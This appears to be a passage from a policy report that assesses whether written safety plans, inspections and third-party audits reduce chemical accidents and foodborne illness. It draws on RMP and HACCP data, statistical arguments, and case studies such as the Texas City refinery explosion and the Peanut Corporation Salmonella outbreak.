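Kleindorfer and colleagues credit RMP with 25 points of that total and consider the 21.5% fall in reported accidents fairly close to it. But the 25 points are a share of the damage before either rule, and by EPA's reasoning they equal half of the damage that remained after PSM. If PSM had already had its effect by the first round, accidents should have halved by the second, but they fell by about a fifth. Some plants may have improved before the RMP deadline, in which case the first-round count already reflects part of the benefit. EPA later lowered its expectations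 and set a goal of reducing accidents by 5% between 2003 and 2011.

European results were also disappointing. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) cites two analyses of major accidents reported under the Seveso directives. One found no significant reduction over the previous 10 to 20 years, and the other found a roughly constant total.

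Rosenthal and colleagues see two possible explanations. Either management systems matter less for preventing accidents than most safety experts believe, or the rules failed to get firms to adopt effective ones. They favor the second, and suspect that many firms, if not most, have a system that doesn't work. This is plausible, but it's hard to test unless someone can recognize an effective system before an accident happens. Otherwise, any accident can be taken as proof that the firm's system was bad, and no evidence could count against the theory that good systems prevent accidents.

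### Why counting disasters takes so long

If a country averages one chemical disaster a year and a new rule halves that rate, how long would researchers have to wait to see the difference?

If disasters occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. The square root of such a count has a variance of about 1/4, whatever the rate, as long as the count isn't very small. The difference between the square roots of two independent counts therefore has a variance of about 1/2, or a standard deviation of about 0.707.

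Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. For that, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Let λ be the expected number of disasters before the rule, and λ/2 the number in an equally long period afterwards. Then

√λ − √(λ/2) = 2.80 × 0.707

0.293 × √λ ≈ 1.98

λ ≈ 46.

If disasters happen once a year and the rule halves that rate, researchers would need 46 years of data before the rule and 46 years after it to detect the change. With ten years on each side, they would have at most about a one in four chance of detecting it. To detect a fall of a quarter, they would need about 219 expected disasters in the period before the rule, which would take about 219 years at the same rate.

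And this is the easy case, because it assumes that nothing else about the industry would change in 92 years.

Pooling many plants helps with less serious accidents, because RMP plants reported hundreds of off-site accidents in each round, easily enough to detect a halving. But pooling doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether one plant's plan works. Rosenthal and colleagues calculate that the average RMP plant has one reportable accident every 40 years. At that rate, a single plant would take about 1,800 years to have 46 accidents.

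Even across thousands of plants, a single accident can change the result. Kleindorfer and colleagues estimated that the changes in deaths, injuries and on-site property damage between the two rounds amounted to a loss of about $2.7 million a year. The loss came mainly from a rise in deaths from 32 to 47. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, which accounts for the whole increase. Without those deaths, the same method gives a benefit of about $19 million a year, which is still less than the cost of complying with the rule, about $23 million a year.

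### Whether smaller accidents can stand in for disasters

Because disasters are rare, researchers could count something more common instead, if it rises and falls with the danger of a disaster. Everyday workplace injuries are an obvious candidate, since a company that takes care to prevent falls and cuts might also take care to prevent explosions. The average RMP plant has about three such injuries a year, more than a hundred times its rate of reportable process accidents.

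In _Linking OII and RMP*Info Data_ (2007), Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues tested this idea by matching 1,086 RMP plants with the injury and illness rates they reported to OSHA between 1996 and 2000. Plants that had a serious process accident had an everyday injury rate 24% lower than that of other plants. Serious accidents were those that caused a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage, or made people shelter indoors.

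Much of this pattern comes from differences between industries. Poultry processors have many everyday injuries but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and large stocks. After adjusting for each plant's hazard score, Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between everyday injuries and process accidents. Plants with more than ten injuries a year per 100 workers appeared to have more process accidents that hurt people, but this could easily have been chance.

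The study can't rule out a moderate relationship, because only 53 of the matched plants had a serious process accident. But it gives regulators no reason to treat a low injury rate as a sign that a plant won't explode. There are also good reasons to expect injury rates and explosion risk to diverge. Reducing everyday injuries quickly lowers a company's workers' compensation costs, whereas the savings from preventing an explosion are uncertain and may never be visible. A manager could keep injuries low by enforcing the use of gloves and handrails, and still put off replacing a corroded pipe.

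Minor process accidents should be a better substitute, since a small leak and a large one can have the same cause. But in the RMP filings, accidents that injured workers fell much more than accidents with off-site consequences, so anyone who used the drop in worker-injury accidents to estimate the drop in off-site ones would have been far too optimistic.

A third option is to measure the quality of management directly, with surveys or audits. Rosenthal and colleagues describe one company where plants with better survey scores tended to have lower injury rates (a correlation of −0.87 across 12 plants). Similar research on process accidents has struggled to find enough accidents to test the scores. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas companies found that installations with better scores for health and safety auditing had fewer dangerous incidents in one year and fewer lost-time injuries in the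 next. But in the second year, installations where management seemed more committed to safety had more dangerous incidents. With so many scores and so few accidents, some of these relationships are probably due to chance.

RMP also requires plants to model their worst-case release, which could show whether potential disasters are getting smaller. Between the two rounds, the average distance that a toxic worst-case release could reach fell by about 380 feet, even though plants held more chemicals. But the model counts only the largest single vessel, so a plant that adds a second tank of the same size doubles its stock without changing its modeled worst case.

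Rosenthal and colleagues propose case-control studies, which medical researchers use for rare diseases. Researchers would start with plants that had an accident, choose similar plants that didn't, and compare their management. This makes much better use of a small number of accidents than waiting for a national total to change. But the researchers would need audits or surveys from before the accidents, because an accident changes how workers and auditors describe a plant. If the plants that later had accidents had scored worse, regulators would have evidence that an audit can identify a dangerous plant in advance.

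## What inspectors and auditors found when they checked the plans

An auditor can identify a dangerous plant in advance only if they can tell a bad plan from a good one. In the early years of HACCP, government reviewers re-examined food plants that inspectors had already visited and found many problems the inspectors hadn't recorded. Studies of workplace and chemical safety have since looked at whether checks reduce injuries and accidents.

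### Seafood plants visited once a year

The FDA began requiring HACCP plans from seafood processors in 1997. By the end of 1999, it had inspected all of the roughly 3,600 firms on its list at least once and had moved from inspecting each firm about every four years to every year. GAO's *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001) examined those inspections.

An inspector usually picked one or two products to examine. GAO sampled records from three FDA districts and estimated that in 48% of inspections, the plant wasn't processing the chosen product that day, so the inspector could check only the paperwork. The FDA's manual recommended a return visit, but the districts said they didn't have the staff. So in about half of inspections, the adherence audit was unlikely to catch a worker who skipped a task and filled in the log anyway.

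The plans were often missing or poor. Of the products the FDA inspected in 1999, 2,470 needed a plan. Firms had no plan for 542 of these, and the plans for another 1,080 had serious deficiencies. The remaining 848, about a third, had a plan that satisfied the inspector.

The FDA's own evaluation gave a better impression. The share of firms whose plans had all the required parts reportedly rose from 31% in 1998 to 44% in 1999. The 44% matches 848 out of 1,928, so it seems to leave out products that had no plan. The FDA said its grading was strict because a plan failed if any of its five main parts was inadequate. But a plan that misses a hazard doesn't control that hazard, however good the other parts are.

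GAO's sample shows how often inspectors found each kind of serious violation where a plan existed. One inspection could turn up several.

| What was inadequate | Adequacy or adherence? | Estimated share of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of hazards | Adequacy | 16% |
| Identification of critical control points | Adequacy | 21% |
| Critical limits | Adequacy | 23% |
| Written monitoring procedures | Adequacy | 16% |
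| Written corrective action procedures | Adequacy | 21% |
| Monitoring in practice | Adherence | 21% |
| Monitoring records | Adherence | 31% |
| Corrective actions in practice | Adherence | 12% |
| Corrective action records | Adherence | 9% |

Neither kind of failure was rare, so an agency that checked only one would have missed a lot.

An inspector also needs some idea of what a good plan contains. FDA inspectors relied on the agency's guide to seafood hazards, which didn't list methylmercury, a poison that can cause serious neurological damage in young children. A swordfish processor could therefore pass an adequacy review without mentioning it. In 1998 and 1999 the FDA tested 18 samples of imported shark and swordfish, and nine met or exceeded the level at which it considers action. The FDA replied that most species contain very little mercury and that people rarely eat shark or swordfish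 because they are expensive, but it was also advising pregnant women to avoid both because of the mercury.

### Meat plants with an inspector every day

Meat and poultry inspectors visit plants every day, so they rarely find the production line idle. In 2002, about 4,100 inspectors oversaw HACCP at about 5,000 plants. GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002) found that they still missed many bad plans.

In 2000 and 2001, FSIS sent expert teams to review the plans at 47 plants in depth. The teams found significant violations at 44. At 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete, and at 35 the plan didn't adequately identify the critical control points. One slaughter plant recognized that incoming animals could carry dangerous bacteria and named USDA inspections as its control for them.

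These 47 plants weren't typical. FSIS chose 31 of them because they had failed two sets of Salmonella tests in a row, and most of the others because tests had found Listeria or E. coli O157:H7. Their failure rate therefore reveals little about the industry as a whole. But 15 of the 47 plans left the pathogen that had prompted the review off their list of likely hazards, even though the plants already had test results pointing to it.

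FSIS also reviewed random samples of plants to see how well its inspectors were working. In three districts, inspectors had failed to record deficiencies in the plans at 51 of 56 plants. Many of the deficiencies were missing documents, which is less serious than leaving out a hazard. But at 15 of the 27 plants in one district, the plan didn't consider biological, chemical and physical hazards at every step.

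The USDA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, visited a mix of problem plants and plants with satisfactory records. Its *Implementation of the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point System* (2000) reports at least one incomplete plan at 14 of 15 plants. The auditors saw no flagrant hygiene violations at any of them, so an incomplete plan didn't necessarily mean a dirty plant.

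### Why daily inspection missed bad plans

FSIS didn't expect its inspectors to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, because they weren't trained to. They used a checklist to see whether the plan had the contents the rule required. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, quoted a leader of the inspectors' union who said the agency had told inspectors that evaluating company plans wasn't the government's role.

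Inspectors also doubted that they could demand changes. At one plant, eight of the 20 plans had no critical control points. One of the eight covered pork sausage, although FSIS's model plan for raw ground products had six such points. The plant had failed its first two sets of Salmonella tests. The inspector in charge saw no problem with the plans, and other inspectors there thought they had no authority to question them.

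Inspectors monitored the controls that a plant's plan listed, so a plant could reduce oversight by listing fewer. FSIS's model plan for fully cooked products had seven control points, but most of the plants that the USDA Office of Inspector General visited listed only one or two for such products. Inspectors and district officials believed that plants kept their plans short to reduce oversight, but a shorter plan also means less paperwork. Plants generally had more controls in operation than their plans listed. One plant knew that a warm cooler was a hazard and monitored its cooler's temperature, but didn't make it a control point.

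The same audit also found that plants often skipped the test for the dangerous species of Listeria after a positive test for Listeria in general, because they had to tell FSIS only about confirmed dangerous bacteria. These plants seem to have acted like the firm in the model described earlier, which avoids looking for hazards it would have to pay to fix.

Inspectors visited daily and could watch whether staff followed the plan, yet they recorded no HACCP violations at 55% of plants in all of 2001. The share ranged from 38% in the Minneapolis district to 66% in the Lawrence, Kansas, district. FSIS officials told GAO that a year without violations was unusual, and one suggested that the inspectors might not understand their duties. In-depth reviews found serious failures to carry out the plan at 43 plants, and at ten of these the inspectors had recorded no violations in the previous 12 months.

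Consumer groups had asked the USDA to review every plan before a plant could use it. Industry representatives called this unnecessary and argued that "it should be assumed that the HACCP plan is valid," according to Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP*. The reviews are strong evidence against that assumption. But advance approval would have achieved little if the same inspectors had used the same checklist.

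### Expert reviews of the plans

In October 2001 FSIS introduced specialist reviewers trained in microbiology, plan design and statistics. After they reviewed 59 plants in one district, FSIS suspended three, threatened 17 with enforcement and told 24 to reassess their plans within 30 days. Districts sent the reviewers to plants that already showed signs of trouble, but the reviewers still found problems that staff who visited those plants every day hadn't acted on.

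FSIS had far too few reviewers. It had 32 in May 2002, and one official thought it might need 500. The Alameda district in California had two reviewers for more than 500 plants and expected to take at least four years to review them all. The Albany district in New York had five reviewers for more than 800 plants and expected to take two to five years.

In a later audit of 15 very small plants, the inspector general found deficient plans at nine, compared with 14 of 15 in the first audit. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point Implementation at Very Small Plants* (2005) partly credits the specialists, who had already assessed six of the 15 plants. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the audits covered different kinds of plant. Auditors did the first audit's fieldwork in 1999, before very small plants had to have plans. FSIS objected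 that 15 plants couldn't represent the thousands of small and very small plants in the country.

By 2007, FSIS still hadn't assessed every processing plant and had no procedure for deciding which to assess first or for following up on what it found. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Issues Impacting the Development of Risk-Based Inspection* (2007) describes a plan to send more inspectors to riskier plants. FSIS recognized that the expert assessments were its best evidence of how well a plant controlled its risks, but left them out of the risk ranking because reviewers had written them as free text. In a later audit, USDA Office of Inspector General's *Food Safety and Inspection Followup on the 2007 and 2008 Audit Initiatives*, the auditors were still asking FSIS to make sure it considered every plant and to set a deadline for assessing the high-risk ones.

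### What happened after inspectors found a violation

Audits make people safer only if firms fix what the auditors find. GAO read 1,180 violation records from 16 plants where inspectors often found problems, and inspectors had marked 559 of the violations as repeats. One plant had 154 violations for visible feces on carcasses, 109 of them repeats, but FSIS neither suspended the plant nor withheld approval of its meat. The inspector thought the findings didn't warrant either step.

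FSIS had no clear definition of a repeat violation. Inspectors at one plant linked violations only if they fell in the same calendar month, while those at another looked back four years. Inspectors were in effect holding plants to different standards, as we would expect when criteria are vague.

Suspensions didn't put much pressure on plants either. GAO examined 60 in three districts and found that FSIS had put 57 of them on hold, 28 on the same day, so that the plant could keep operating while it made corrections. FSIS policy limited these holds to 90 days, but they averaged 316 days in 30 cases that closed after the policy took effect. FSIS replied that the average had since fallen to 105 days, though that figure included suspensions for poor sanitation and left out cases that were still open.

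The FDA was slow to approve warning letters to seafood firms, too. Its headquarters was supposed to approve them within 15 working days, but took an average of 73 days in 2000, according to GAO.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm carries out an unprofitable plan only if the expected penalty for not doing so is high enough. A suspension that is put on hold the same day costs a plant almost nothing, so the expected penalty was probably close to zero for many plants.

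More recent reports describe similar problems. The USDA's inspector general found that pig slaughter plants repeatedly broke rules with little or no consequence, according to Quality Assurance Magazine. Inspectors recorded 69 violations in a year at the Boar's Head plant behind a 2024 Listeria outbreak, according to Meat+Poultry. Lawmakers criticized the USDA for not taking stronger action, Fortune (2025) reported. The FDA inspected only 13.5% of the country's food facilities in 2023, down from 18.0% in 2017, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities*.

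### Missing documents and failures in practice

None of these reviews measured whether inspections prevented harm, but a study of workplace safety in California comes closer. Since 1991 the state has required employers to have a written injury prevention program, train workers, look for hazards and fix them, and investigate injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), a study for the research organization RAND, compared how injuries changed after different kinds of citation.

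Inspectors cited employers under this rule in about a quarter of inspections. Usually they cited only the lack of a written program, for which the average penalty was about $150. Injuries didn't fall noticeably after these citations. In about 5% of inspections, they cited a failure in practice, such as not training workers or not investigating injuries. Injury rates at those firms fell by more than 20% over the next two years.

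Inspectors visited both groups, so a visit alone doesn't explain the difference. But they may have inspected firms more closely after an unusually bad year, and injuries at those firms would probably have fallen anyway. Or they may have imposed other penalties at the same time. The result still suggests that making a firm write the missing document does little by itself, and that checking what the firm does may help.

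OSHA reached a similar view of oil refineries. In 2007, two years after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, it began a national campaign of refinery inspections. It told inspectors to compare employers' process safety documents with what happened on site, explaining that employers typically had extensive documents but didn't follow them adequately.

OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) lists the five parts of the PSM rule that inspectors cited most often: information about the process, hazard analyses, operating procedures, equipment maintenance, and managing changes to the process. Some of these concern whether the plan is adequate, and others whether staff follow it. Refineries had been required to audit themselves every three years since the 1990s, so their own audits had often missed such problems or failed to get them fixed. The inspection campaign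 had no comparison group, and citation counts can't show whether it prevented any accidents.

### Third-party certification in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's own safety program, Responsible Care, provides a better test of outside checks. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, started it in 1988 and requires its members to take part. At first nobody outside the industry verified that members kept their commitments. In 1992 a campaign group asked 192 participating plants nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but these didn't check whether firms complied with regulations.

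From 2005 the association required members to have an independent auditor certify their management systems by the end of 2007 and recertify them every three years. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, tested whether this reduced accidents. They used difference-in-differences to compare participating plants with similar plants outside the program before and after 2005, drawing on 21,741 yearly observations of 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010.

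They found no statistically significant effect on work-related accidents overall, on fatal ones, or on those that involved a violation of the program's codes or of process safety rules. The result held when they controlled for OSHA inspections and penalties, and when they used two methods to adjust for firms choosing whether to join.

Li and colleagues suggest that plants had little left to gain, because preventing accidents was already in their own interest. They cite an earlier study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran that found Responsible Care did reduce accidents between 1988 and 2001, before it had outside auditors. They also cite evidence that, after certification began, participants cut pollution more than other plants did. Outside pressure might matter more for pollution, because it mostly harms people outside the firm. But an explosion can harm the neighbors too, and in that case the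 firm's own interest isn't enough incentive to prevent it.

The result has other possible explanations. An effect that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially when the outcome is as rare as a serious accident. Many members weren't yet certified in 2005 and 2006, which would dilute any effect in those years. The association had also introduced a security code in 2002 and a new management system in 2003, so the years before 2005 aren't a clean baseline for measuring the effect of certification.

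The auditors were certifying management systems, and a plant can have a well-organized one and still misjudge how a reaction might run out of control. The certified firms all belonged to a program that had existed for 17 years, so the study is evidence that this kind of certification didn't produce a large fall in accidents at firms that already had safety programs. It didn't test expert review of each plant's hazard analysis.

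### EPA's third-party audits

EPA has considered private auditors for RMP sites since the rule was new. *Third-Party Inspection as an Alternative to Command and Control Regulation* (Kunreuther, McNulty and Kang, 2002) drew on pilot projects in Delaware and Pennsylvania to argue that private inspections combined with insurance could persuade many firms to manage their risks better. Insurers could charge less to firms that passed, and EPA could concentrate its few inspectors on firms that did not take part.

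The 2017 rule instead required an outside audit after a reportable accident, or when the regulator thought conditions at a site could lead to one. The firm would still choose and pay the auditor, but the rule set standards for the auditor's competence and independence. EPA argued that firms' own audits had failed to find or fix problems at sites that went on to have accidents.

Industry groups objected that outside auditors know less about a process than the people who run it, that too few were qualified, and that the independence rules would exclude many of the best ones. When EPA dropped the audit requirement in 2019, it argued that it could deal with the worst sites through enforcement instead of imposing the cost through a general rule. Supporters of outside audits replied that enforcement reaches few sites and depends on how many inspectors the agency has. EPA brought the requirement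 back in 2024, again for sites with a reportable accident.

One option in EPA's February 2026 proposal would keep the requirement only for sites with two reportable accidents in five years, which would exempt nearly every site. At the average rate of one reportable accident every 40 years, a site has about a 12% chance of at least one accident in five years and a 0.7% chance of two or more, if accidents are independent. Some sites have far more accidents than average, so the real difference between these chances is smaller, but two or more accidents in five years would still be much less common than one.

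The agency withdrew the 2017 requirement before it took effect, and the deadline for complying with the 2024 version has not passed, so neither rule has produced evidence on whether the audits work.

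## Accident investigations and field studies of firms that had plans

An accident investigation can show how one plan failed, but it's hard to draw conclusions from it without knowing how common the same faults are at plants that had no accident.

Suppose ten plants in an industry of 1,000 have an explosion, and investigators find serious gaps in the plans at nine of them. If 800 of the 1,000 plants have such gaps, the explosion rate is 9 in 800 at plants with gaps and 1 in 200 at the others, so a gap roughly doubles the risk. If only 300 plants have gaps, the rates are 9 in 300 and 1 in 700, so a gap makes an explosion 21 times as likely. The ten investigations would have the same findings in both cases.

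### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without draining any. The tower overflowed, and the liquid shot out of the top of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapor probably ignited when it reached an idling truck. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers, some of which stood as close as 121 feet from the drum below the stack.

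The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), based on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents, reports that BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, completed a hazard analysis of this unit in 1993 and updated it in 1998 and 2003. None of the three versions identified the risk that overfilling the tower could send liquid out of the stack.

The 1993 team had listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling. A separate safety review concluded that overfilling wasn't a credible scenario, because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. But nobody put these instruments on the refinery's list of critical equipment, and investigators found no record of any work on the gauge in the five years before the explosion. The gauge covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower. Shortly before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the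 real level was 158 feet, and the backup alarm never sounded.

The teams could have learned of the danger from the refinery's own history. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and most startups had produced high liquid levels in the tower. Neither Amoco nor BP investigated these events. The 1998 team didn't consider two documented incidents from 1994, and the 2003 team didn't consider one from 1999.

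Staff also didn't follow the plans they had. The startup procedure required operators to drain liquid from the tower as they filled it, but they didn't. Nobody carried out the pre-startup review that should have cleared nonessential people from the area. One of the trailers was there without the authorization that BP's own policy required. Operators had some reason to depart from the startup procedure, because it was out of date and didn't address recurring problems. An adherence auditor who caught the departure would have had to determine whether the staff or the procedure was at fault.

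BP had sent auditors from its other sites in 2001 and 2004 to meet the federal requirement for an audit every three years. Each time, they had one week to audit a refinery with more than 30 process units, and they focused on management systems rather than on what people did in practice. By comparison, British inspectors spent 80 to 150 days a year on each refinery in the United Kingdom.

Even so, BP's auditors found many of the weaknesses that later contributed to the explosion. In 2001 they reported that 9% of the recommendations from hazard analyses were still open, some of them since 1993, and that some operating procedures didn't match what staff did. In 2004 they found that 20% of open action items were overdue. They also found that many relief valves had no engineering documents, which the refinery had known for about ten years.

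The refinery had financial reasons not to fix these problems. Between 1998 and 1999 it cut its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by $33 million, or 45%. In 2004 BP executives asked for another 25% cut in refinery budgets. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that at least one member of BP's executive board had by then seen safety audits that pointed to underinvestment.

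OSHA put little pressure on BP before the explosion. It had carried out one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998. In the 20 years before the explosion, it collected $77,860 in penalties there, less than $4,000 a year. Afterwards, it found 301 willful violations and fined BP more than $21 million.

### The same weaknesses at four other refineries

The Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel, which former Secretary of State James Baker chaired. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries. Its report is unusually useful because it covers four refineries that hadn't just had a disaster.

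The panel found significant safety problems at all five refineries. BP's audits mainly checked that each refinery had the management systems the law required, and BP doesn't appear to have used the audits to find out whether those systems worked. It also relied on its own staff as auditors.

Auditors kept finding the same problems. At the Toledo refinery, they found 44 pressure safety valves overdue for testing in 2001 and 54 in 2004. Across BP's refining business, 2,378 action items were open in mid-2005, and almost a third were overdue. At the refinery in Carson, California, staff marked audit findings as closed once they had a plan to fix the problem, so an auditor could not have told from the number of closed findings how many problems had been fixed.

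Similar weaknesses existed at refineries that didn't explode, so they can't fully explain why Texas City did. They could still have raised the risk at every refinery. With five refineries and one disaster, it could easily have been chance that Texas City was the one that exploded.

The panel's consultants also found a problem at the Whiting refinery in Indiana that shows how hard it can be to fix a known fault properly. Some vessels there had a relief valve mounted above a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to relieve pressure. Pressure had built up between the two, which can stop the disk from bursting when it should. BP alerted its other refineries at once, but three months later the consultants found that Texas City had missed a chance to correct a related fault. Later that year, Indiana's safety agency alleged similar problems with disks in another part of Whiting.

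### The South Wales butcher

In September 2005 an outbreak of E. coli O157 in South Wales made more than 150 people ill, most of them children at 44 schools. Thirty-one people went to the hospital and a five-year-old boy died, according to the Food Standards Agency (2009), Britain's food regulator. The main source was cooked meat from John Tudor and Son, a butcher in Bridgend. The Welsh Assembly set up a public inquiry led by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington.

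The business had a HACCP plan, which local inspectors were responsible for checking. Pennington found fundamental flaws in the plan that the inspectors had missed, according to FarmingUK's *Inquiry into E coli case in Wales where butcher was jailed*. The owner, William Tudor, had also falsified safety records and lied to inspectors.

But some of the problems were visible. The butcher used one vacuum-packing machine for both raw and cooked meat, so bacteria could spread from raw meat to meat that was ready to eat. One inspector visited five times in 2005 and knew about the machine. According to barfblog's *E. coli butcher failed to follow food safety rules*, she told the inquiry that she had accepted the manager's explanation of how staff would clean it between uses, and that she hadn't thought the business posed an imminent risk. The business also kept cooked gammon at higher temperatures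 than its own plan allowed.

Another inspector admitted she hadn't checked Tudor's claim that his staff had food hygiene certificates. Tudor later admitted they had never been trained. The officer responsible for advising on the HACCP plan had been in his job for only a few months and had no experience with this kind of business, according to barfblog's *E.coli butcher*.

Pennington still put responsibility for the outbreak "squarely on the shoulders" of Tudor, and thought the existing hygiene rules should have been enough to prevent it. The inspectors' mistakes are more relevant to whether audits work, because a regulator has to expect that some firms will lie. The inspectors visited often and had legal powers to enter the premises and enforce the rules, but they lacked the expertise to judge the plan and were not suspicious enough to test what the managers told them.

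The inquiry also criticized checks elsewhere in the supply chain. An abattoir had been allowed to keep slaughtering despite repeated failures, and the process for buying school meat was "seriously flawed in relation to food safety," according to barfblog's *E. coli report*. A later review, the Food Standards Agency's *Food and feed law enforcement in Wales* (2019), found that local authorities had built Pennington's recommendations into their procedures. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that inspections improved, since Bridgend's inspectors also had procedures in 2005.

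### Peanut Corporation of America

In 2008 and 2009, peanut products containing Salmonella made nearly 700 Americans ill and were blamed for at least nine deaths, as 6abc reported at the time. The products came from Peanut Corporation of America, which supplied peanut paste and other ingredients to larger food companies. Federal law didn't yet require peanut processors to have HACCP plans, so the case is about private audits, which many food companies used in place of their own inspections.

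Peanut Corporation paid a private firm, AIB International, to audit its plants. AIB rated the Georgia and Texas plants "superior" in 2008, according to Supermarket News. Kellogg, a major customer, relied on AIB's ratings of the Georgia plant and never did its own audit. Schmit (2009) quotes Representative Bart Stupak, whose subcommittee investigated the outbreak, as saying AIB rated almost every client "excellent" or "superior". If so, customers could learn very little from a good rating.

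Nestlé sent its own auditors and turned the company down as a supplier. They found the Georgia plant "filthy" in 2002, in the words of Representative Henry Waxman, and found major pest control problems at the Texas plant in 2006, according to Restaurant Business' *Just how reliable are third party inspections*. This is close to the test proposed earlier, which compares auditors' findings when the firm pays and when someone else does. The comparison is imperfect because Nestlé's visits were years before the AIB ratings, and the plants could have changed in between. Nestlé may also have had stricter standards. But the difference is what we would expect if auditors are more lenient with clients who pay them.

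The company's president also knew of positive Salmonella tests and didn't tell customers or the FDA, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*. Kellogg said the auditors should have examined the plant's test results, Perishable Pundit reported. But an auditor who asked only for the results the company chose to share could have missed the positive ones. Taking samples or getting results directly from the laboratory would have made the auditor much harder to mislead.

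In criticizing AIB, members of Congress emphasized a message in which an auditor told the plant manager, "You lucky guy, I am your AIB auditor." According to Food Engineering, AIB replied that the message was about scheduling a 2009 audit that never took place. That is a fair explanation of the message, but not of the earlier ratings.

Government inspectors did no better before the outbreak. Georgia's agriculture department inspected the plant in October 2008 and reported only minor violations. The FDA found major problems with sanitation and the plant's design only after the outbreak. The firm paying its auditors therefore can't be the only reason checks fail. At a hearing in March 2009, Kellogg asked Congress to require every food company to have an FDA-reviewed safety plan, and to have the FDA inspect high-risk plants every year, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers grill food companies over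 use of tainted ingredients*.

In a similar case, a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower, 95% and a "superior" rating before a Listeria outbreak in 2011, despite noting several deficiencies, according to CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*. The farm washed its melons in water without chlorine, which the FDA later considered a probable cause of the contamination. An audit that adds up scores on dozens of items can give a firm a high mark even when one of its failings is serious enough to cause an outbreak.

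### BP's plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico

On April 20, 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. The well leaked for 87 days and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, by the government's estimate.

American law requires offshore operators to write spill-response plans. The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's plan the year before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. The presidential commission that investigated the spill criticized both the plan and its approval in its report, *Deep Water* (2011).

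BP's spill plan assumed a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the highest flow from the real leak. According to the plan, BP's contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. Skimming vessels actually recovered about 3% of the oil, or roughly 150,000 barrels over the whole spill, less than a third of the recovery capacity claimed for a single day. The comparison is slightly unfair because much of the oil stayed deep underwater or dispersed before skimmers could reach it, but a plan for a deepwater leak should have allowed for that.

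Other errors suggest that nobody had read the plan carefully. BP listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the animals that a spill might harm, and one scientist it named as a wildlife expert had died years earlier. Four other oil companies had almost identical plans, and three of those also mentioned walruses. We would expect this if firms write plans to get approval, because they would copy text that regulators have already accepted, and the regulator would learn little about each firm.

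The plan covered responding to a spill, not preventing one, so a better plan wouldn't have stopped the blowout. It might have reduced the damage, or made regulators realize how little the industry could do once a deepwater well was out of control.

### Which failures a better audit would have caught

The table sorts the failures in the four cases.

| Case | Hazard or control missing from the plan | Plan not followed | Known problems left uncorrected | Checker unable or unwilling to see |
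|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Liquid overflowing from the tower to the stack | Tower filled without draining; people not cleared from the area | Overdue repairs, tests and recommendations | One-week audits, mostly of management systems |
| South Wales | Fundamental flaws in the HACCP plan | Gammon held at the wrong temperature; false records | Abattoir kept operating after repeated failures | Inexperienced inspectors who accepted explanations |
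| Peanut Corporation | Unclear | Unclear | Contamination and sanitation problems | Auditor paid by the firm; test results withheld |
| Gulf of Mexico | Realistic capacity to recover oil | Not the main failure | Unclear | Regulator approved unrealistic claims |

A better adequacy review could probably have caught the gaps in the plans. At Texas City, a reviewer with process experience could have asked for records of every past release from the stack and checked whether the hazard analysis covered each one. In the Gulf, a reviewer could have asked how BP had calculated its recovery figure and whether anyone had ever achieved it. Reviewers would have needed time and enough expertise to know what to ask, but no secret information.

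But this was harder than it looks in hindsight. Investigators already know which tower overflowed, while an auditor in 2004 would have faced thousands of valves, vessels and alarms. Comparing the plan with past incidents is more realistic than relying on the reviewer to imagine every possible accident.

Better adherence audits would have helped where the auditor could observe the practice directly. The vacuum packer is the clearest example, since an inspector could see it on any visit. False records are harder to catch, but inspectors can check them against evidence the firm doesn't control, such as samples, unannounced visits or interviews with staff away from their managers. Refinery startups are rare, so an auditor with one week probably wouldn't see one.

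A better audit would have helped much less with the uncorrected findings. BP's auditors had already reported overdue work, and another accurate report would only have added to a list that managers weren't completing. Somebody needed the power to make BP finish the repairs, or to shut down the unit until it did. Peanut Corporation's customers, by contrast, had that power, and Nestlé bought elsewhere after its auditors reported what they found.

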